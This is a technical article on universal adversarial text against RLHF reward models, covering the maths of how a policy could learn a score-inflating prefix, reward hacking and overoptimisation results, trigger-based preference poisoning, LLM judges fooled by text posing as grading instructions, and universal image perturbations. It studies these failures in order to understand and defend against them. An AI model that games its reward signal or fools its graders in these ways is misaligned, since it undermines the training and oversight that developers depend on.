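# Universal and Transferable Adversarial Inputs Against Reward Models in RL Fine-Tuning

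## Reward models, RL fine-tuning and what counts as a universal attack

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Because people are too slow and expensive to grade every answer the model writes during training, developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning (RL), the language model being trained is called the policy.

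A reward model approximates human judgement, and it makes mistakes. An adversarial input is a text that a person or search procedure finds by looking for those mistakes. Here, it is a text that makes a bad answer score high. It is universal if the same text works on most prompts, an idea that comes from research on image classifiers. If the reward model that a laboratory trains against had this weakness, and the text could raise the scores of unsafe answers as well as silly ones, training might teach the policy to write that text.

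The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, as the classic recipe. OpenAI first fine-tuned a base model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained a reward model on competing answers to 33,000 prompts, then ran RL against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. Later recipes have many more stages, and much of their RL uses problems with checkable answers. Learned reward models are still used, though. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with a published recipe, combines checkable rewards with preference reward models.

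### From preference pairs to a score

The training data for a reward model are triples: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The labels come from human annotators, from a carefully prompted language model, or from both, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes. The usual way to turn such comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

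$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means a coin toss. A gap of 2 means a predicted preference of about 88%, and a gap of 4 about 98%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A pair with a gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13.

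Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change this loss. A raw score of 7 is meaningless alone, so a study of attacks has to report the increase over a baseline. The loss also constrains the model only on the kind of text that the pairs contain. Annotators rarely see an answer that opens with a string of stray symbols, so training does little to constrain the score for such an answer. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that this thin coverage is why reward models give high scores to poor answers of an unfamiliar kind.

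The reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top. It reads the prompt and response as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the linear layer converts the internal state at the last token into a single number, the score. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, so those tokens affect the score only through their influence on the last token's internal state.

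Other scorers work differently, and a weakness in one kind need not exist in another. An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade a text or compare two texts, and it replies in words or marks. According to the RLHF textbook, judges still tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on tests of scoring accuracy. Because a judge follows instructions, it has a vulnerability that a scalar reward model lacks, which is that text inside the response can be disguised as part of the grading instructions. A verifier, in the sense relevant to these attacks, is an LLM judge that checks a response against a reference answer. (Older papers on mathematics use the word for a trained network that predicts, token by token, whether a solution will end in the right answer.) Rule-based rewards, such as a program that compares two numbers, use no learned model.

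People often confuse the scorer with the training algorithm. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO, a popular RL algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, as robust by construction to corrupted preference data because it uses no learned reward model. That is true of GRPO with rule-based rewards, but the algorithm works equally well with a learned reward model, and Bukharin and colleagues list it among the standard ways to maximise such a model's score.

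### The training objective

With the reward model fixed, RL looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\; r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of training prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before RL. The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ but leaves it less room to increase reward.

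As a hypothetical example, suppose the policy learns to open every response with a fixed ten-token prefix and otherwise writes as before, and the starting model gave each of those tokens a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence is then $10 \times \ln 1000$, or about 69. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is about 3.5 points of reward per response, so the prefix improves the training objective only if it raises the score by more than that. The best possible policy under this tradeoff between reward and divergence has an exact formula, which theorists use to work out how common such a prefix would become.

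In practice, the RL algorithm searches for $\pi$ in small steps. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. It can reinforce only responses that the policy has sampled.

### Access to the scorer, and where the text goes

How easily someone can find a weakness depends on their access to the system. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda from the nonprofit FAR.AI, distinguishes three levels: white-box (access to the weights and source code), gray-box (the ability to submit queries) and black-box (only general knowledge of how the evaluation might work). Many attack papers use "black-box" more loosely, for any attack that needs only queries.

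White-box access is powerful because it gives the attacker gradients, which estimate how replacing each token would change the score. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) run HotFlip, a gradient-guided attack, alongside cruder edits that need only the scores, such as deleting characters or swapping words. Their search tries 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 scored texts per response. They note that a scorer can look misleadingly robust when tested with smaller budgets.

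A policy in ordinary RL training has the middle level of access. It receives a score for each response it writes but no gradient from the reward model. A string found only by white-box search therefore proves that the weakness exists, but training might never find it.

The position of the adversarial text also matters. A reward model that reads the prompt and answer as one sequence may respond similarly to text at the end of the prompt and text at the start of the answer. The difference matters for training because the policy writes only the answer. If the policy writes the text at the start of its answer, that text also conditions everything it writes afterwards. A suffix comes too late to affect the content before it, but it is right next to the token where the reward model computes its score.

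A different kind of attack replaces the whole response. Bukharin and colleagues train a second language model to write complete answers that a reward model overrates, including answers without any punctuation and answers with random text in the middle. These answers expose a real defect in the reward model. But they don't show whether a prefix would raise the score of a dangerous set of instructions, because a replacement attack doesn't have to keep any particular content.

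### Three adversaries

The first possible adversary is the policy itself, which Tamber and colleagues write "can be viewed as an adversary" that tries throughout training to exploit the reward model's limited robustness. According to the FAR.AI agenda, when a helper system supplies the training signal, exploiting the helper is part of the main system's objective. In a risk table that it labels subjective, the agenda rates the incentive to exploit the helper as high for RL on a learned reward and low for imitation learning, where the model copies demonstrations. A commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* attributes the problem to the design, because anyone who builds a system to maximise a grader's output takes on the problem of making the grader robust to adversarial inputs, which the commenter considers absurdly hard.

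Other papers describe the same events without an adversary. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy and getting poor performance on the true reward as a result. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and proves that over the set of all stochastic policies this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Hacking is therefore possible for practically any imperfect reward, even without an attacker or strange strings. The theorem does not show how easy the hacking is, or whether a short text would suffice. Bukharin and colleagues describe reward hacking as a failure to generalise, in which the policy drifts to responses unlike those in the preference data, where the scores are unreliable.

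If the policy is an adversary, the reward model should be judged by its worst case, and any string that fools it counts as a failure. If the problem is poor generalisation, the reward model should be judged by its error on responses the policy is likely to reach, and fresh labels for those responses may fix it. The second view seems closer to how training currently works, and the FAR.AI agenda itself acknowledges that the "adversary" may just be gradient descent. But the first view is right that the policy pushes the reward model's errors in one direction. Random errors would partly cancel out over many responses, whereas RL selects the responses that the reward model scores too highly.

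*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early statement of the research programme behind reward models, takes a position between the two. It lists vulnerability to adversarial inputs as one possible source of "reward gaming", in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward function, and distinguishes this from tampering with the machinery that computes the reward. It also notes that an agent, unlike a researcher with an image editor, may be unable to synthesise arbitrary inputs and has to produce deceptive observations through its environment. This restriction is weaker for a language model, which can in principle emit any string of tokens and is limited only by the low probability of most strings. The paper reports that agents learned to exploit reward models that were frozen during training, and recommends updating the reward model alongside the agent so that people can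 correct loopholes as they appear.

The second adversary is an outsider whose text reaches a scorer. Tamber and colleagues describe people who plant passages in a search engine's collection so that ranking models place advertising or misinformation near the top. Their earlier work found that inserted text also fools LLM judges of relevance. Such an outsider needs only one inflated score at the right moment, not a training run.

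The third corrupts the preference data before the reward model is trained. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes poisoned examples that train a reward model to prefer compliance with harmful requests whenever a particular trigger is present. The attacker chooses the trigger and plants its effect, so success is little evidence of weaknesses in an unpoisoned reward model. A less capable attacker only flips labels, so that the rejected response is marked as the chosen one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses such flips for DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It observes that a corrupted preference affects the final policy less directly and less predictably than a corrupted numerical reward does.

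### Four conditions for a universal attack on training

A text must meet four conditions to make RL fine-tuning teach a model unsafe behaviour, and most experiments examine only one or two of them.

A universal attack must work across prompts. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of texts that make chatbots comply with harmful requests, calls it intra-model transfer when a suffix optimised on one prompt also succeeds on others. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of tested prompts on which the text succeeds. Definitions of success vary widely. When Tamber and colleagues edit a rejected response, they count a success only if it overtakes the chosen one. When they insert an unrelated sentence into a chosen response, they count any rise in score. Bukharin and colleagues' basic test requires the reward model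 to prefer the response that a trusted "gold" scorer ranks lower. Their strict test requires an above-average reward and a gold score deep in the lower tail. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps in synonyms, succeeds on 18.8% of their test prompts under the basic test and on none under the strict one.

The adversarial text must work across models, which the suffix study calls inter-model transfer. An attacker who cannot see a lab's reward model would have to develop the text on a public one and hope that it also works on the lab's. Transfer between two chatbots is only indirect evidence of transfer between reward models, since making a chatbot comply is different from raising a score. This test is not strictly necessary when the adversary is the policy, because the policy trains against the same reward model it exploits.

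The unsafe content must stay intact and score high. Let $g$ be the safe-unsafe gap, the score of a safe response minus the score of an unsafe response to the same prompt. If the added text raises the unsafe response's score by $\Delta_u$, the unsafe response outscores the unmodified safe one only when $\Delta_u > g$. With a gap of 4 and a lift of 2, the reward model still predicts an 88% preference for the safe response. An outside attacker needs only $\Delta_u > g$. But a policy can also add the same text to the safe response, raising its score by $\Delta_s$, so for unsafe content to win in the long run, $\Delta_u - \Delta_s$ must also exceed $g$. A prefix that adds three points to every response would teach the policy to write the prefix followed by a safe answer.

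An edit that preserves a response's content can still fail this test. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for paraphrases and other meaning-preserving edits that reverse a reward model's choice, using only pairs that the model first ranked correctly. Such reversals show that wording can outweigh substance in the model's choice, but they bear on safety only when one of the two responses was already unsafe.

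Finally, the policy has to sample the text before RL can reinforce it. The ten-token prefix from the earlier example has a probability of $10^{-30}$ under the starting model, so no training run will sample it by chance. RL could still learn it a few tokens at a time if the first few already raised the reward. The policy is much more likely to find a stock phrase in plain English, because it already writes such phrases and writing them more often adds little KL penalty.

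## Theory: when training against a reward model spreads an adversarial prefix

The exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how common a prefix would become if training reached that policy, and what reward-model scores would be needed for unsafe answers to spread with the prefix. Real training runs only approximate that policy.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a prompt $x$, take each response's probability under the reference model, multiply it by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$, and rescale:

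$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the training objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

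The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls this exponential tilting and treats it as an idealised form of RL with a KL penalty.

The exponential amplifies small score differences. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores one point higher than another has its probability relative to the other multiplied by about 22,000.

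### A one-in-a-million prefix

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the reference model's responses open with a certain prefix, and that the prefix adds $D$ points to the score of whatever follows. Assume also that the text after the prefix has the same mix of content as responses without it. Everything except the prefix then cancels, and the odds that the best policy uses it are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{D/\beta}$$

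With $p = 0.000001$ and $D = 2$, the outcome depends almost entirely on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{D/\beta}$ | Share of responses with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 240,000,000,000,000,000 | practically 100% |
| 0.1 | 490,000,000 | 99.8% |
| 0.15 | 620,000 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.005% |

The break-even point, where half of all responses carry the prefix, is $D = \beta \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, or about $13.8\beta$. A policy that always writes the prefix diverges from the reference model by 13.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty is 1.4 points, less than the 2 points gained from the prefix. At $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty is 2.8 points, which exceeds the gain.

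The threshold depends on the logarithm of $p$, so rarity gives only limited protection. Reducing $p$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$ raises the required lift from $13.8\beta$ to $20.7\beta$. A stock phrase that already opens 1% of responses needs a lift of only $4.6\beta$, which is less than half a point at $\beta = 0.1$.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) provide a real case at the opposite extreme. They ran a gradient-guided search for high-scoring token sequences on Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best sequence scored 2.24, against a baseline of 0.33 for the chat model Llama 2, but its log-probability under Llama 2 was about −1,340. If all other responses scored 0.33, $\beta$ would have to fall to about 0.0014 before the best policy wrote this sequence half the time. Writing it in 1% of responses adds 13.35 nats of KL divergence, nearly as much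 as writing the one-in-a-million prefix every time, and raises the average score by about 0.019 (the paper gives 0.026, which doesn't match its own scores). White-box search produces strings like this, and a KL penalty of ordinary strength is enough to keep the policy from writing them.

### Whether training would find the prefix

The formula describes where training would end, and RL may never get there. The chance that 100,000 samples from the reference model contain the one-in-a-million prefix at least once is

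$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

The policy needs about three million samples to have a 95% chance of writing the prefix at least once. With one response to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 RL prompts, the chance is about 3%. Writing it once doesn't guarantee that it will spread, since one update makes the prefix only somewhat more probable, and the policy may not write it again for a long time.

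These odds improve sharply if half the prefix earns half the reward. Suppose the first few tokens have a probability of one in a thousand and add one point even without the rest. The policy will write them about 100 times in 100,000 samples, which is enough for RL to make them common. Once they are common, the remaining tokens will also appear regularly if they follow the first few with a probability of one in a thousand. A study that reports only the score of the full prefix therefore doesn't show whether training could find it.

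### Why a uniform bonus does not favour unsafe answers

A prefix can spread through the policy's outputs without making the policy any less safe. In the invented scores below, the gap $g$ between safe and unsafe responses is 4, and the prefix adds 2 to every score.

| Invented scores | Without prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response | 3 | 5 |
| Unsafe response | −1 | 1 |

The gap is 4 in both columns, so the policy learns to put the prefix in front of safe answers. Let $u$ be the share of unsafe responses under the reference model, with $\Delta_u$ and $\Delta_s$ again the lifts to unsafe and safe scores. Among responses with the prefix, the best policy's odds of unsafe to safe are

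$$\frac{u}{1-u}\; e^{(\Delta_u-\Delta_s-g)/\beta}$$

When the two lifts are equal they cancel, and the odds are the same as without the prefix.

If the bottom-right score is 7 instead of 1, the prefix adds 8 points to unsafe answers and still adds 2 to safe ones. With $u = 1\%$ and $\beta = 0.2$, about 83% of the best policy's responses are unsafe and carry the prefix. The uniform prefix appeared in only 2.2% of responses at the same $\beta$. A selective prefix is far more dangerous than a uniform one, and an experimenter can tell them apart only by adding the prefix to both safe and unsafe answers.

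A ceiling on scores can have a similar effect. Some attacks on LLM judges drive the score to its maximum. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 10, normally giving a safe answer 8 and an unsafe one 2, but gives 10 to any answer with the prefix. Safe and unsafe answers with the prefix then score the same, so the best policy writes the prefix followed by safe and unsafe content in the reference model's original proportions. Training doesn't favor unsafe content over safe content, but it no longer discourages it, which matters if the reference model needed RL to become safe.

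Two further cases complicate the claim that a uniform bonus is harmless. The first is temporary and arises during training. If the bonus were 5 instead of 2, an unsafe answer with the prefix would score 4, more than the 3 for a safe answer without it. If the policy happened to try the prefix on unsafe answers first, RL would reinforce those answers until safe answers with the prefix, which would score 8, became common enough to displace them.

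In the other case, the prefix itself makes unsafe content more likely, as a promise to comply might. Suppose that half of the reference model's continuations are unsafe after the prefix, compared with 1% without it, and that safe answers score only 0.1 higher than unsafe ones, with $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy's unsafe share is then 27% with the prefix and 0.4% without it, even though the prefix adds the same bonus to every score. The effect disappears when the gap between safe and unsafe scores is 4, so it matters mainly for prompts where the reward model scores safe and unsafe answers almost equally.

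### Low test error is not enough

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out preference pairs. Suppose a reward model is perfect on responses without the prefix and badly wrong on responses with it. A test set of 10,000 pairs drawn from the reference model has a 98% chance of containing no prefix, so the flawed model will probably be as accurate on the test set as a perfect one. Training against it can still produce the policy that is unsafe 83% of the time. Low error on the data therefore does not guarantee low regret, the true reward a policy gives up compared with the best one available.

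A guarantee requires a limit on both the size and the frequency of the errors. If all responses deserve the same score and the reward model overrates a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them by at most $B$ points, those responses make up less than half of the best policy's output as long as $\beta$ is greater than about $B/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For errors of up to 10 points on one response in a million, $\beta$ must be at least 0.72. At that setting, a response that is truly one point better becomes only four times as likely, so a $\beta$ large enough to protect against errors also limits legitimate improvement.

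Another approach is to distrust scores where there is little data. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for rewards that are linear in known features. A policy trained on the reward model that best fits the comparisons can fail, whereas one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data satisfy a coverage condition. Preference data contain almost no strings of stray symbols, so a pessimistic reward model would lower their scores.

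### How true quality rises and falls during training

Most training runs stop well before the policy reaches $\pi^*$. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI's Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens on the way, replacing human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

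They used two methods. One was RL. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast true quality improves at first, and $b$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at $d = e^{a/b}$. If the law still holds that far, a run that continues to about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak will have lost everything it gained. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it at $n = 60{,}000$.

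Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and so allowed more optimisation. Policy size mattered much less, as policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It ended the rise in divergence sooner but did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. This is consistent with the prefix calculation, in which $\beta$ determines how far the policy moves but does not correct the scores.

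Refreshing the reward model helps more, at least in theory. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ equal stages and training a new reward model for each raises the final gold score by $b\,d\log k$. They assume that the constants stay the same across stages and that the stages' distances $d$ can be added together.

Later experiments extended the law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the RL formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and gets half the error of a simple quadratic fit. Aouad and colleagues took the amount of preference data into account, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They found that the highest gold score reached grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 30,000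 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 11%. They recommend increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a budget too large for the data risks overoptimisation.

These results tell us less about universal prefixes than the clean curves suggest, because the experiments had little chance of encountering one. Aouad and colleagues evaluated 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, about a million in total, so a prefix with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled would appear about once on average. They also imitated RL by reweighting those responses, which cannot build up a prefix token by token. Their proof avoids the problem too, by using an ideal proxy that gives the average score to any response the data provide no information about, whereas a real reward model can give such a response a very high score. Gao and colleagues state that their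 results do not cover a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, because their models were too weak to do that, and that the law may not hold for stronger models.

These experiments also measure quality with a gold reward model, so a prefix that raised both the proxy's and the gold model's scores would look like an improvement in quality. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the synthetic results might not carry over to human judgement.

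### Errors so large that no penalty contains them

Under the break-even formula, there could be a reward model for which no value of $\beta$ is large enough. Kwa and colleagues work out when this happens by writing the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error, and asking how often extreme scores occur under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ct}$ for every positive $c$. In the prefix calculation, if the scores are heavy-tailed, then for any $\beta$ some responses have a score greater than $\beta$ times the logarithm of their rarity.

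Their central theorem is that with heavy-tailed scores, a policy can reach any average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs a policy whose scores exceed a high threshold $t$ with probability $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average. For example, suppose scores exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the reference policy, and the new policy scores above 10,000 once in 1,000 responses. The average reward rises by more than 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. With an exponential tail, where the reference probability is $e^{-t}$, the same construction gives a divergence of about 10 nats.

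The policy in the proof behaves like the reference model nearly all the time but occasionally writes something that gets an extremely high score. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, the policy's average true value ends up no higher than the reference model's. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof shows only that such a policy exists. Kwa and colleagues note that many other policies also earn high reward, and that training dynamics determine which one RL finds. They think it is more likely that both reward and divergence from the reference model will grow.

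The encouraging theorem needs stronger assumptions. If the error $X$ and the true value $V$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty towards zero raises the average true value without limit. This result can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every level of true value but is large only for mediocre responses. Selecting for very high scores then selects mediocre responses, because only their errors are large enough to produce such scores. Adversarial text fits this pattern, since the error depends on what the response contains.

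To test whether reward models are light-tailed in practice, they examined Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B. On 16,000 responses that began with five random tokens and continued with text from Llama 2, Starling's scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the evidence for Starling was ambiguous. They conclude that open reward models are probably light-tailed, but note that they searched only a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

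The decline that Gao and colleagues measured is therefore puzzling, because light-tailed and independent errors should not produce it. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that error and true value are not independent, although they also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Either way, a light tail only rules out scores high enough to outweigh every penalty. The one-in-a-million prefix adds two points, which is compatible with a light tail, and it still comes to dominate the policy's outputs at $\beta = 0.1$.

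Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, as Kwa and colleagues point out. But a cap set too low creates a ceiling where the safe-unsafe gap vanishes.

### Training for the worst plausible reward

The reply from robust optimisation is to stop trusting any single reward model. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy, measured on the reference policy's behaviour, equals a chosen number $\rho$. They then look for the policy with the best result under the least favourable of these functions. With the proxy $\hat r$ rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the worst case has a closed form:

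$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] \;-\; \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]^2}$$

Here $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the policy has moved. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more often the policy writes something, whereas $\chi^2$ grows with the ratio itself. Moving the one-in-a-million prefix to 99.8% of responses costs 13.8 nats of KL divergence but almost a million units of $\chi^2$. Applied to a policy that changes nothing except its use of the prefix, the formula makes the prefix worthwhile only if

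$$D > \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{p(1-p)}}$$

That is about 917 standard deviations of the proxy score at $\rho = 0.4$, the value Liu and colleagues used for RLHF. In principle, this objective rules out rare adversarial prefixes almost completely.

The protection depends on several assumptions, including that the true reward belongs to the chosen set, so someone has to know $\rho$ in advance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it and suggest estimating it from a sample with trusted labels. A bad choice can lower the true reward. In their traffic simulation, training with $\rho = 0.3$ improved the true reward from −1,004 to −750, while $\rho = 0.9$ lowered it to −1,337.

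The policy must also stay within behaviour that the reference policy could produce, because the correlation puts no limit on rewards anywhere else. A language model gives almost every string some probability, so this condition holds in theory. In practice, the method uses a second network, trained on samples from both policies, to estimate how much more often the policy writes each text than the reference policy does. This ratio is hard to estimate for a prefix that never appears in the reference samples, and Liu and colleagues suspect that their network misses rare events. Where they detect behaviour outside the reference policy's range, they exclude it from the worst-case scores they report.

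The RLHF experiment used a proxy reward based on a 70-million-parameter model, and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The robust policy reached a true reward of 16.32, against 15.97 for the reference policy and 16.51 for an earlier method that penalises $\chi^2$ divergence without optimising for the worst case. Its calculated worst case was much better, at −0.10 instead of −1.84. The robust policy had a slightly lower true reward than the earlier method in exchange for protection against reward functions that may not resemble the true one. The experiment didn't search for adversarial text.

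Rare strings are also the easiest case for this defence. If a phrase already opens 10% of the reference model's answers, the robust threshold falls from 917 standard deviations to about 3, and the ordinary KL threshold at $\beta = 0.1$ is only 0.22 points. Policies can exploit such phrases while still producing familiar text, and at least one observed policy collapsed onto stock openers.

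## Experiments on image classifiers: one perturbation for many images

The calculations above assume that some text raises most scores. The first evidence that trained networks have this kind of weakness came from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers already knew how to tailor a perturbation, a faint change to the pixels, to one picture so that a network misclassified it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single perturbation could make a network misclassify most pictures, including pictures not used to find it.

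### How the algorithm builds a perturbation

Write $\hat k(x)$ for the class that the network assigns to image $x$. The algorithm looks for a perturbation $v$ that satisfies

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_x\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\xi$ limits the size of the perturbation, and $1-\delta$ is the target fooling rate, the share of images whose class changes. With $p=2$, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. With $p=\infty$, it applies to the largest change in any single pixel value. The search goes as follows:

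1. Start with $v = 0$ and a set of training images.
2. Take the next image $x_i$. If adding $v$ already changes its class, skip it.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra step $\Delta v_i$ that carries $x_i + v$ across the decision boundary, the surface where the network switches from one class to another.
4. Add that step to $v$. If the result exceeds the size limit, project it back, which means replacing it with the nearest vector inside the limit.
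5. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling rate on the whole set. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

The smallest step can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated it with DeepFool, which uses the network's gradients to move towards the nearest boundary. The search therefore needs white-box access. Projection can undo progress on earlier images, and Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, point out that the loop is not guaranteed to reach its target.

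Shuffling the images produces a different perturbation. Five perturbations made this way for one network were nearly perpendicular, so a defence that blocks one may not block the others.

### Fooling rates and the comparison with noise

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested it on 50,000 others. They limited either the perturbation's Euclidean length to 2,000 or its largest pixel change to 10. Each limit is about 4% of the corresponding value for an average image, which has a length of about 50,000 and a largest pixel value of about 250. The perturbations were almost invisible.

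Fooling rates on the six networks ranged from 82.0% to 90.3% under the length limit and from 77.8% to 93.7% under the pixel limit. The rates on unseen images were within about 2.5 points of those on the images used in the search. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images.

Random noise is much weaker. On the CaffeNet network, a random vector of length 2,000 changed the class of only 10% of images, compared with 85% for the universal perturbation. To fool a typical image, random noise would need a length of about 20,000.

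A fooling rate includes all changed predictions, even those that go from wrong to right. Shafahi and colleagues therefore report accuracy instead. Their universal perturbations, found with a faster method, lowered the accuracy of ResNet-152 from 76.8% to 16.4%.

GoogLeNet assigned perturbed images from many classes to a few "dominant" ones, although the algorithm that computed the perturbation had no target class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these dominant classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

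### Which networks share the weakness

The researchers also tested each perturbation on the other five networks. The table gives fooling rates under the pixel limit. Each row is the network they made the perturbation for, and each column is the network they tested it on.

| Made for | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 56.5% |
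| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 64.0% | 57.2% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 93.7% | 71.8% | 47.4% | 48.4% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 84.0% | 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 46.2% | 43.8% | 45.5% | 78.9% |

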